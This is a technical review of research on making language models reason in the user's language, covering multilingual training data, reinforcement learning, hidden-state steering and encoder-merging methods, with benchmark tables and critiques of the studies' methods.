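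With only the instruction, Qwen3.5-4B almost always reasoned in English on PolyMath and scored 40.3%, 29.2 points more than Tiny Aya L2-Thinker. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that Qwen also outscored the English-reasoning Tiny Aya by 21.7 points, and they attribute this part of the gap to the lack of reinforcement learning in their own training. The remaining 7.5 points come from the language of the reasoning trace and equal 40% of the English-reasoning Tiny Aya's score.

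Tiny Aya L2-Thinker's reasoning traces are short, averaging under 2,000 tokens, and it rarely got stuck repeating itself. Qwen3.5-4B, when forced to reason in the user's language, had repetition scores above 0.4 on open-ended writing and above 0.6 on following instructions. It scored more than 25 points lower than Tiny Aya L2-Thinker in the languages with the least web text, but slightly higher in those with the most.

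A reasoning trace in the user's language can still lead to a bad answer. One Korean user wanted to decline a wedding invitation without mentioning money. Magistral reasoned mostly in English and replied in a mixture of Korean, German and English. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker reasoned in Korean and wrote a fluent Korean letter that blamed an unexpected financial situation. GPT-4.1, which graded the replies, gave the letter 5 out of 7 for naturalness and 1 for following instructions. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker's trace also included a note that the request broke no policy. This habit probably comes from GPT-OSS-120B, so the Korean reasoning may follow habits copied from an English-language model.

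### Languages without reasoning traces

Tiny Aya L2-Thinker's training data had no translated reasoning traces for nine of the languages in the MGSM results. The model still reasoned in those languages 94.9% of the time on average, compared with 97.1% for the 25 languages with traces. The rate was nearly 100% in Burmese, Shona, Xhosa and Wolof, but 73.4% in Galician. Reasoning in the user's language instead of English lowered MGSM accuracy by an average of 4.8 points in the nine languages and 2.2 points in the other 25.

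The base model supports these languages and the ordinary instruction data covers them, so training had taught the model to answer in them but not to reason in them.

Even with about 4,500 Yoruba traces, the model reasoned in Yoruba on only 52.0% of the MGSM problems. The other models also had low rates in Yoruba, so classifier errors may partly explain the result. The classifier probably also mislabeled some Croatian text, since the Croatian rate was 97% on common-sense questions but 23% on open-ended writing. Croatian is so similar to Bosnian and Serbian that a classifier can easily confuse them.

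Mofakhami and colleagues ran smaller experiments with translated traces in up to ten languages to find out what makes reasoning in the user's language spread to other languages. The more languages had traces, the more often the model reasoned in languages that had none. On MGSM, the in-language rate for languages without traces rose from 14% with one language to 35% with two and 60% with ten. On the instruction-following test, it rose only from 10% to 16%.

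Ordinary instruction data had a larger effect. Increasing its share of each batch from 0% to 10% raised the in-language rate on MGSM in languages without reasoning traces from 46% to 89%, and accuracy from 49% to 67%. This is useful for low-resource languages because such data is much easier to obtain than long traces. The best share was between 20% and 30%. At about 40%, the model began to skip reasoning altogether.

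### Why mixing worked better than adding languages later

Strong English reasoning models already exist, so adapting one would take less compute than training on a mixture from the start. Mofakhami and colleagues compared three approaches using reasoning traces in ten languages. In mixing, they trained the base model on English and translated traces together. In sequential training, they trained it on English traces first and then on translated ones. In merging, they trained a separate model for each of five regions and averaged the models' parameters.

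Merging gave the most accurate answers, but the merged model mostly reasoned in English. In languages with traces, it reasoned in the user's language 59% of the time on mathematics, 17% on following instructions and 49% on common sense, compared with 99%, 95% and 100% for mixing. Averaging the regional models apparently cancelled what each had learned about choosing a language. Sequential training produced the most in-language reasoning in languages without traces, but the model lost some of its earlier ability and gave less accurate answers.

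When the mixed model didn't reason in the user's language, it almost always used English, while the sequentially trained model might use any of the other languages from its later training. Developers can plan for occasional English traces, for example by translating them, but it is harder to plan for a Tamil question that might produce a trace in Korean or Zulu. These comparisons covered MGSM, common sense and instruction following, so they don't show which method is best for competition mathematics.

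### Magistral and M-Thinker

Mistral used reinforcement learning to make Magistral reason in the user's language, with a reward for staying in it. Magistral supports 24 languages, and Mistral trained in-language reasoning in six besides English: French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. In Mofakhami and colleagues' tests, this behavior carried over to some other European languages but seldom to non-European ones. On MGSM, Magistral wrote 98.0% of its reasoning traces for Czech questions in Czech and 97.6% of those for Greek questions in Greek, but the rate was 6.7% for Japanese and 1.2% for Arabic. Across all tests, the rate fell from 72% in the languages with the most web text to 5% in those with the least.

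M-Thinker kept to the user's language more consistently than Tiny Aya L2-Thinker but was weaker at everything except mathematics. It was trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on mathematics in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. It scored 32.6% on the non-English parts of PolyMath, almost three times as much as Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, but averaged 30.0 out of 100 for open-ended writing, compared with Tiny Aya L2-Thinker's 85.8. These results are consistent with the idea that training on a narrow set of problems improves performance on them at the expense of others, although the two models also started from different base models.

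### ReasonXL: shifting an existing model

Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, followed the sequential approach with far more data. They used Qwen3-32B to translate the questions, reasoning traces and answers in open English datasets into German, French, Spanish and Italian. The resulting parallel corpus has the same 2.5 million examples in each of the five languages, about 11 billion tokens per language.

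The corpus was large enough for Gurgurov and colleagues to measure how often machine translation of traces goes wrong. About 77% of the translated examples passed every automatic check, compared with 97.2% of the English originals. In 3% to 4% of the translations, Qwen had copied its own instructions into the text, usually at the start of the trace. Some passages were in capital letters, most often in German. Gurgurov and colleagues repaired or removed these examples and discarded those whose final answer no longer matched the English one, but no native speakers checked the rest.

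They then trained a separate version of two reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and OpenThinker3-7B, for each target language. Fine-tuning on the translated traces came first. Reinforcement learning followed on 20,000 translated mathematics problems, with this reward:

reward = 1.0 · correct answer + 0.2 · right language + 0.1 · format + 0.3 · repetition

The repetition term is zero or negative, so it acts as a penalty. Before training, both models reasoned only in English. After fine-tuning, they reasoned in the target language in 72% to 97% of cases, and after reinforcement learning they did so in all cases. The table gives average accuracy on six tests and, separately, accuracy on the science test GPQA.

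| Model and language | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | GPQA before | GPQA at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 39.4 | 36.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B, French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 36.1 | 33.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, German | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 | 44.3 | 28.6 |
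| OpenThinker3-7B, Italian | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 29.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Spanish | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 | 49.7 | 31.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, French | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 47.9 | 31.6 |

Fine-tuning changed the language of reasoning but lowered accuracy, especially in OpenThinker3-7B. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy in German and Italian back to its starting level or higher. Gurgurov and colleagues describe this as the first time anyone has moved a model's reasoning entirely to another language while matching its performance in English.

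The GPQA scores don't support this for hard problems. OpenThinker3-7B's scores ended 13 to 18 points lower in every language, on a test where random guessing would score 25%. Assuming the model guessed at random on every question it couldn't solve, it could solve about 33% of the Spanish questions before training and about 8% afterwards. In German and Italian, gains on school mathematics, reading and regional knowledge offset this loss in the average score. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so it may have restored some skills but not others.

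Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, criticise the *ReasonXL* experiment for comparing each trained model with the original, because the change in score then mixes the effect of the new language with the effect of the extra training. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on the English part of the corpus raised its average score on English tests from 74.3% to 77.0%, which shows that the extra training alone has an effect. A fairer test would compare the German model with one trained on the same German questions and answers but with English reasoning traces.

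### Equal training in both languages

Lasbordes and colleagues carried out this fairer test. They used Google's Gemma 3 to translate about 500,000 English reasoning examples into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. Gemma sometimes looped on long texts or dropped the trace, so they translated each example in pieces of about 2,000 tokens. For each language, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same questions and answers, one with traces in that language and one with English traces. They trained each version on 10 to 11 billion tokens.

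| Language | Five tests, in-language | Five tests, English-pivot | AIME, in-language | AIME, English-pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 61.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 47.7 | 59.7 |

Reasoning in the user's language lowered average scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points across five tests covering school and competition mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The loss was largest on AIME, the competition mathematics test, at 5 to 7.5 points in four languages and 12 in Swahili. The two versions scored about the same on programming, and in Swahili the in-language version did better on school mathematics (93.2% against 89.7%).

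These gaps are much smaller than earlier ones. Barua and colleagues found a gap of about 17 points on AIME in French with the same base model but only 1,000 traces per language. Much of the gap in earlier studies therefore came from too little training in the language. The average gap still depends on which tests are included, and it would be larger with more competition problems.

More training also narrowed the difference between languages. With 100 million tokens each, the Swahili version scored about 18 points below the French, German, Spanish and Chinese ones. With 10 billion, the gap was about 7 points. Translating this much text takes a lot of computing time. Lasbordes and colleagues needed about 750 hours on a high-end processor for each billion tokens, which implies roughly 24,000 hours for their five languages. Translating the same amount of data per language into the 44 languages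 of Tiny Aya L2-Thinker would take about nine times as long, so many developers may be able to translate only a few thousand traces per language.

### How far reasoning is independent of language

Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that reasoning is largely language-agnostic, meaning that a model can learn to solve problems in one language and write out the solution in another. The best support comes from languages with no reasoning traces in the training data, such as Shona. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker solved 47.6% of the Shona MGSM problems while reasoning in Shona, and its counterpart that reasons in English solved 48.8%. The model must have learned most of its mathematics from English traces and used it in Shona.

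This is not a full explanation, because the language of the trace matters more on hard problems than on easy ones, both for Tiny Aya and in the more controlled comparison. Misreading the question can't explain the loss in accuracy. When Lasbordes and colleagues gave their Swahili version the AIME problems in English, it still reasoned in Swahili and solved 51.6% of them, while the English-pivot version solved 59.7% after reading them in Swahili.

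Swahili traces take about 1.5 times as many tokens as English ones, so some may have reached the length limit. But length cannot explain the result for Chinese, where the translated examples were almost as long as the English ones and accuracy on AIME still fell by 5.2 points. Translation errors could be a cause, since they affect the in-language traces most. Lasbordes and colleagues therefore regard the gap they measured as an upper limit, which better translations would lower. The model may also reason less well in a language that it saw less of in pretraining. No experiment has yet separated these two causes, because nobody has a large set of long traces written originally in Chinese or Swahili to train on.

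Performance on hard mathematics also depended on the amount of English data. When Mofakhami and colleagues added English traces to a model trained only on the multilingual data, its mathematics scores rose steadily, but its scores on open-ended writing and following instructions hardly changed. English was the only language with two million traces, though, and a similar amount of German might have worked as well. In Lasbordes and colleagues' experiment, each language had about the same amount of training, and the English-trained version still scored highest on English questions. It averaged 77.0%, while the others, reasoning in their own languages, averaged between 72.4% and 74.5%. That advantage could come from translation errors, from pretraining or from both.

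A larger model doesn't necessarily reason in the user's language. The strongest models in Mofakhami and colleagues' comparison, including Cohere's Command A+ and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are far larger than Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, but they sometimes reasoned in another language even when the prompt told them to use the user's.

### Whether more languages make reasoning worse

Longpre and colleagues found that a model of fixed size learns each language less well when it is pretrained on more of them. Mofakhami and colleagues argue that this "curse of multilinguality" doesn't apply to reasoning. In their experiments, accuracy was about the same whether they trained on reasoning traces in one, two or ten languages besides English, both in the languages with traces and in those without. The result is more convincing because the model was small, and small models should suffer most from competition between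 languages.

But the experiment was unlikely to show much competition between languages. Each had at most 5,000 traces, so ten languages added about 50,000 to the 1.7 million in English. The base model had also learned the languages during pretraining, so any loss from covering so many would already have occurred. Fine-tuning taught it when to use them, which probably takes much less capacity.

This experiment tested models on MGSM, common sense and following instructions, and the final model lost little accuracy on any of these by reasoning in the user's language. It did not include PolyMath, where the final model lost 40%, so it is unknown whether a model trained on one language would solve more hard problems in that language than a model trained on ten.

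Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Adding training languages raised average accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but in Dobler and colleagues' experiments it widened the advantage of reasoning in English. Training on more languages therefore seems to help a model keep reasoning in the user's language with little loss of accuracy on easier tasks, but nobody has yet tested its effect on hard mathematics with enough data in each language.

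## Separating reasoning from language inside a trained model

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's parameters. Several newer methods leave the parameters alone and change the hidden state while the model works. They assume that this state is roughly a sum of two parts:

state = reasoning part + language part

For the problem about Asha's oranges, the reasoning part would hold something like "12, take away 5, add 8", and the language part would record that the text is in Swahili. If researchers could separate the two, a model that solves the problem in English could apply the same reasoning in Swahili. The patching experiments showed that a model can carry the concept "book" from one language to another, but a chain of reasoning steps is more complicated.

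Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, looked for a split between language and arithmetic in Gemma-2-9B. They gave it ordinary texts in five languages and short sums such as "3*1-2=?", written in digits or in words. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the hidden states for texts from those for sums at every layer after the input. However, it could also perfectly separate ordinary texts from factual questions with numerical answers, so perfect separation is weak evidence of two distinct abilities. School word problems always fell on the language side of the boundary and formed their own cluster. The arithmetic in Asha's problem may therefore be harder to separate from language than the arithmetic in a bare equation.

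### Removing the language part

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed part of the language-specific component from the hidden states of ten open models and tested whether the models reasoned better. The models have 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and eight of them write reasoning traces.

To estimate the language part, they used 7,500 mathematics problems that Google Translate had put into ten languages. At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of every problem and averaged these states for each language. The problems are the same in every language, so the averages should differ mainly because of the language. Zhao and colleagues then split each average into a part that all languages share and a few directions along which they differ:

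average(language) ≈ shared part + Σ *c*(language, *i*) · *v*(*i*)

Each *v*(*i*) is a direction in the model's internal space, and *c* gives a language's position along it. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions that account for most of the differences. There are always fewer directions than languages, and they are perpendicular to the shared part. The following formula then removes them from the hidden state for a new question:

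new state = state − λ · Σ (state · *v*(*i*)) *v*(*i*)

The product in brackets measures how far the state extends along direction *i*, and λ sets the fraction of this to remove. Suppose there is only one language direction, and a state has 3 units along it and 5 units elsewhere. With λ = 0.4, the 3 becomes 1.8 and the 5 stays the same. With λ = −0.4, the 3 becomes 4.2, so a negative value strengthens the language part.

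In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues removed up to 40% of the language part in the middle layers and strengthened it by up to 40% in the higher layers, where the model settles on its output words. They applied both changes only to the tokens of the prompt. For five of the models, the table shows average accuracy on MGSM across eleven languages and how often they replied in the language of the question.

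| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same language before | Same language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6 | 80.0 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2 | 85.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.7 | 48.2 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 56.4 | 60.5 |

Accuracy rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points and 1.7 on average. Accuracy in English also rose, by about 1.0 point, so the gap between English and the other languages narrowed by less than a point. Gains were often larger on other tests, reaching 5.9 points on a test of common sense and 4.0 on a machine-translated version of MMLU. Zhao and colleagues report gains of more than 10% in Swahili for several models, but these must be relative gains, because the largest rise in their tables is 6 points. In one model, the Swahili MGSM score doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%,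 which is 8 more problems out of 250.

The smallest gains may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues chose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the best results, which favours the method. They also report two scores for the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B on the same test, 56.4% and 55.8%, which differ by as much as the whole gain for Qwen3-4B. They did not remove random directions of the same size for comparison. Still, a rise in all ten models is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

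The paper also describes the method as about as good as further training. On Qwen2.5-3B, removing the language part scored 59.0%, compared with 60.3% for reinforcement learning and 49.1% for fine-tuning on translated traces. But each language's fine-tuning score is a multiple of ten, which suggests that it comes from about ten problems, too few for a useful comparison.

### What happens to the user's language

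Removing more of the language part raised accuracy further, but the models then began to answer in English. In QwQ-32B, the share of Thai questions answered in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40% at the strongest setting, while accuracy in Thai rose by more than 10 points. The language of replies to English and Chinese questions hardly changed. Replies to Bengali and Swahili questions shifted to English much as Thai replies did, so the speakers whose accuracy could improve most were also the most likely to get an answer in English.

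Removing the language part in the lower or middle layers kept most replies in the right language, but removing it in the upper layers did not. The main experiments therefore strengthened it in the upper layers.

Part of the large gain in Thai may come from the switch to English, as it did in reinforcement learning. The gains were much smaller with settings that kept replies in the user's language. Zhao and colleagues checked the language of each reply with an automatic classifier that doesn't measure fluency, so it is unknown how natural the replies were.

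### Steering towards English and back

A simpler method adds a vector that points from the user's language towards English. Lim and colleagues calculated one from 50 questions that existed in both languages:

*v* = average of (state for the English question − state for the same question in the user's language)

Researchers added a multiple of the steering vector *v* to the model's state at the last token of a new question. Gemma-2-2B was most accurate when the vector was scaled up two to three times, and subtracting it lowered accuracy sharply. On the reading test Belebele, low-resource languages written in Latin script gained most. The vector helped models with 27 and 32 billion parameters much less. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it could make the answers agree more with the English ones while making them less accurate. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't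 show whether a steered model could still write a solution in Swahili.

*Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests this separation on written solutions. Its method, MRRE, adds two vectors to the model's internal states. The reasoning vector is the average difference, over 100 problems, between the states at the end of the model's English solutions and at the end of its solutions in another language, such as Thai. The language vector is the difference between the states for "Please answer this question in Thai", written in Thai, and for the same request to answer in English. In Qwen2.5-7B, MRRE adds the reasoning vector near layer 20 and the language vector three layers later. After each addition, it rescales the state to its original length.

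The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MGSM in seven languages, and the share of replies in the right language.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Replies in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.9 | 84.7 |
| Reasoning vector only | 71.3 | 26.2 |
| Both vectors | 70.0 | 92.7 |

The reasoning vector alone made the model answer mostly in English. Adding the language vector restored the user's language but removed 1.3 of the 4.4 points gained. Li, Feng and colleagues report that using both vectors raised scores by an average of 5.5 points across four tests and six models, three of which also accept images. They built the vectors for text models from MGSM problems, which may inflate the MGSM scores. The method added only 0.4 milliseconds to the 32.1 the model took per token.

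### Transferring reasoning features

Song and colleagues tried to transfer only the parts of the hidden state that matter for solving problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of features:

state ≈ constant + Σ *z*(*f*) · *d*(*f*)

Each feature *f* has a fixed direction *d*(*f*), and *z*(*f*) is its strength at the current token. The autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features, and only a few are active at a time.

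To choose features for Korean, they collected the problems that the model solved in English but failed in Korean. For every token of these solutions, they recorded the strongest feature. They kept features that appeared in the correct English solutions but never in the failed Korean ones, and ranked them by the number of English solutions they appeared in. They discarded the top half, since the most common features tend to reflect general writing habits, and used those between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The weight of each chosen feature is the difference in its average strength between correct solutions in the two languages:

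*w*(*f*) = average *z*(*f*) in English − average *z*(*f*) in Korean

change to the state = α · Σ *w*(*f*) · *d*(*f*)

The model reads the question normally, and the method then applies the change at layer 20 for every token the model writes. α sets only the overall strength, so the change is the same size at every step of every problem.

Most of the chosen features don't seem to be specific to English. Of 28 features that Song and colleagues examined for Korean, 25 were active in both languages and three responded only to English words ("of", "the" and "to"). Some responded to ideas such as quantity or equality. A feature that responded to the Korean word for "need" had a peak activation of 28.0 in Korean and 63.6 in English, which fits the idea that a model has the relevant features but uses them less in Korean.

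Song and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap that steering closed:

recovery = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy in the reference language − accuracy before)

The reported recovery, without training or translation, is 25% to 33% for Gemma-2-9B on two mathematics tests. These figures are averages over the target languages (Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili, depending on the test), with English or Spanish as the reference language.

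| Model and test | English reference | Spanish reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH-500 | 31% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MGSM | 26% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU-ProX psychology | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 24% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MGSM | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-ProX psychology | 15% | 20% |

The gains look large as percentages because many of the gaps are small. Recovering 36% of Gemma's gap between Thai and English on MGSM meant raising accuracy from 78.4% to 82.4%, or ten more problems solved. The percentages are higher for Spanish features because the models score lower in Spanish than in English, so the gap is smaller. English features raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average, and Spanish features by 1.8.

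The control experiments give mixed support. On MATH-500, suppressing random features lowered accuracy in Thai and Korean, but in Vietnamese it gave slightly higher accuracy than suppressing the chosen ones (52.3% against 51.8%). The English results are better evidence, since suppressing the chosen features lowered the score by 4.8 points on average and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.7. The method also chose features using the correct answers, apparently to the same problems it was then tested on, so the gains might be smaller on new problems.

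Unlike strong removal of the language part, feature steering rarely changed the language of the reply. In 37 of 40 settings, the share of sentences in the user's language changed by less than 1.5 points. The largest change was in Vietnamese, where steering with Spanish features lowered the share from 99.0% to 89.7%. In Bengali, features chosen for Korean or Thai raised Gemma's MGSM score from 75.6% to 78.8%, while features chosen for Bengali raised it to 81.2%. In Telugu, the largest gain was 1.2 points.

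### Joining a multilingual encoder to a reasoning model

Steering can't supply knowledge that a model didn't learn in training, such as the fact that *anampa* means "she gives him". Another approach is to take a model that reasons well in English and attach a second network that handles many languages well. The second network is usually an encoder, which turns text into hidden states but doesn't generate text. A small trained connector converts those states into a form that the reasoning model can use. The connector has about 3 million parameters in *LangBridge*, an early version from 2024, and about 9 million in *MindMerger* (2024), compared with billions in the reasoning model.

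Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual Reasoning via Steerable Model Merging*, describe one of the newest versions, ST-Merge. It joins the encoder of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, to MetaMath-7B, a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained on English mathematics problems. A Swahili question takes two routes into the reasoning model. On one, the encoder reads it and the connector converts the result. On the other, the question enters as ordinary tokens. The reasoning model receives both, one after the other:

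input = [start; *w*(A) · converted encoder states; separator; *w*(B) · ordinary token states]

Earlier versions always gave both routes the same weight. ST-Merge calculates the weights for each question with a small network that takes account of both versions and of the language:

[*w*(A), *w*(B)] = 1 + tanh(network output)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so each weight lies between 0 and 2, and a weight of 1 leaves that version unchanged. Training has two stages, and the encoder and the reasoning model stay frozen in both. First the connector learns from translation examples, and then the weighting network learns from mathematics problems in several languages.

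The table gives MGSM accuracy. "Low-resource" is the average of Bengali, Thai and Swahili, and the last column covers ten languages.

| Method | Swahili | Low-resource | English | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B alone | 6.8 | 6.9 | 68.8 | 38.3 |
| Translating the question | 37.6 | 41.2 | 65.5 | 50.6 |
| MindMerger | 57.2 | 53.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| LayAlign | 58.4 | 56.4 | 66.4 | 59.0 |
| ST-Merge | 58.8 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 60.0 |

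Adding an encoder raised Swahili accuracy from 6.8% to nearly 60%, a far larger gain than any steering method achieved. Adjustable weights contributed much less, raising the average by 3 points from the 57.0% reached with fixed weights. ST-Merge is only 1 point ahead of LayAlign, which draws on all of the encoder's layers instead of just the last.

The model may still misread questions. In one Swahili problem, John runs 60 miles a week. He runs for 3 hours on one day and half as long on each of two others, and the question asks for his speed. ST-Merge read the 3 hours as 3 miles, got a total of 6 "miles" and divided 60 by 6. Its answer of 10 miles per hour was still correct, and the paper presents this as a success.

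Other researchers haven't always reproduced these scores. *MERLIN* (Uemura, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) reports an MGSM average of 25.1% for LayAlign with the same kinds of encoder and reasoning model, compared with 59.0% in the table above. For MindMerger, it reports 51.1% instead of 57.3%. Differences of a few points between these methods are therefore weak evidence of which is best.

Uemura and colleagues' own method, MERLIN, trains the connector first on general translations, then on translated mathematics questions, and finally on translated questions with their answers. It then slightly adapts the reasoning model on English problems. The researchers attached the encoder of a small NLLB translation model to Gemma-2-9B and tested the combined model on AfriMGSM, a version of MGSM in 16 African languages. Average accuracy rose from 19.8% to 50.6%, close to GPT-4o's 52.6%. Accuracy rose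 from 13.6% to 54.0% in Yoruba and from 3.6% to 26.0% in Wolof.

Some of this improvement comes from extra mathematics training. On the ordinary MGSM, MERLIN raised Gemma's English score by 9.6 points, about the same as the average gain over all ten languages (9.5). The gain in Bengali, Thai and Swahili was 13.7 points. The 30.8-point gain in the African languages is too large to come from better mathematics alone, so the encoder must have helped the model understand the questions. The model answers in English, so a Yoruba speaker needs a translation.

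### Comparison with translating the question

Three of the steering studies report Swahili MGSM scores for Qwen2.5-7B. The last row of the table repeats the result from *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* for the same model with Google Translate.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removing language directions | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Feature steering with English features | 15.2 | 19.6 |
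| Reasoning and language vectors | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Translating the question | 16.0 | 63.1 |

Translation gained about ten times as much as any other method. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that misreading accounts for most of the gap in Swahili. Steering can't add vocabulary, and feature steering doesn't begin until the model has finished reading. The difference is small in languages the model reads well. In Spanish, translation added 3.6 points, removing language directions added 1.2, and the two vectors added nothing.

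The encoder methods are closer alternatives to translation because they also help the model understand the question. They score much higher than translation in Li, Xu and colleagues' table, but the translation baseline looks weak. It scored only 65.5% on the English questions, which need no translation, while MetaMath-7B alone scored 68.8%. The baseline's drop to 37.6% in Swahili also suggests a poor translator, because Google Translate had brought ChatGPT's Swahili score close to its German one.

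*MindMerger* made a fairer comparison by using the same translation model for both approaches. Adding the translation to the original question, rather than replacing it, raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 5.9 points. Using the encoder's hidden states instead of a written translation increased the lead over replacement to at least 6.6 points. A developer who already translates questions could therefore try keeping the original text in the prompt, which needs no new training.

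The methods also differ in speed and in what they require. Steering adds about 1% to the time per token, but it needs a set of parallel problems and access to the model's hidden states, so users of a commercial model can't apply it themselves. An encoder reads each question only once, which is quicker than writing out a translation, but training the connector requires translated text in every language. Translation works with any model, and Selective Translation reduces the computation by translating only some of the questions.

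Researchers have tested the encoder methods described here on models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the steering methods on models with up to 32 billion, where Lim and colleagues found little benefit. Researchers have also tested translation on much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Removing language or moving towards English

The methods may produce all of these gains just by pushing the model's state towards English, the language in which it has had the most training. That would be a simpler explanation than a separation of language from reasoning.

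When Zhao and colleagues removed the language directions, the hidden states for other languages moved towards those for English, while the English states hardly changed. Even Qwen's Chinese states moved towards English, although its developers trained it on a great deal of Chinese. If the method removes only language, it should move every language towards a common centre, so these results suggest that the centre already lies near English. Liu and colleagues also found that models' hidden states in high-resource languages are closer to their English states than those in low-resource languages are.

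Other results don't fit so well. When Li, Feng and colleagues reversed their reasoning vector to push Qwen2.5-7B's early layers away from English, average accuracy over eight languages rose from 67.9% to 70.9%, almost the same as with the usual method (71.0%). They suggest that a pull towards English in the early layers distorts the question before the model has processed its meaning. But the reversed vector lowered accuracy in the version of the model that accepts images, and in Lim and colleagues' small Gemma model. Song and colleagues' Spanish features helped about 70% as much as their English ones. This counts against a purely English effect, though Spanish may work because the model's internal states for Spanish are close to those for English.

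An experiment could separate the two explanations by steering towards a centre that contains no English. For a Thai question, researchers could calculate the average state over several languages, leaving out English and Thai, and remove any part of the resulting vector that points towards English:

*d* = average state of the other languages − average state of Thai

*e* = direction from Thai to English, with length 1

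neutral vector = *d* − (*d* · *e*) *e*

Researchers could compare the neutral vector with an English vector and a random one, all of the same length. If the neutral vector raised accuracy as much as the English one and the random vector did not, the gain would come from removing what is specific to Thai. If only the English vector helped, the method would work by shifting the model's processing toward English.

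The comparison should include a model trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, such as LLM-jp, because the shared centre and English may be too close to tell apart in a mostly English model. It should also include questions on which English is a disadvantage, such as when the school year starts in Japan. If asked this in Japanese, a model that had lost only the language part should still answer April, but one that had moved towards English might answer September.
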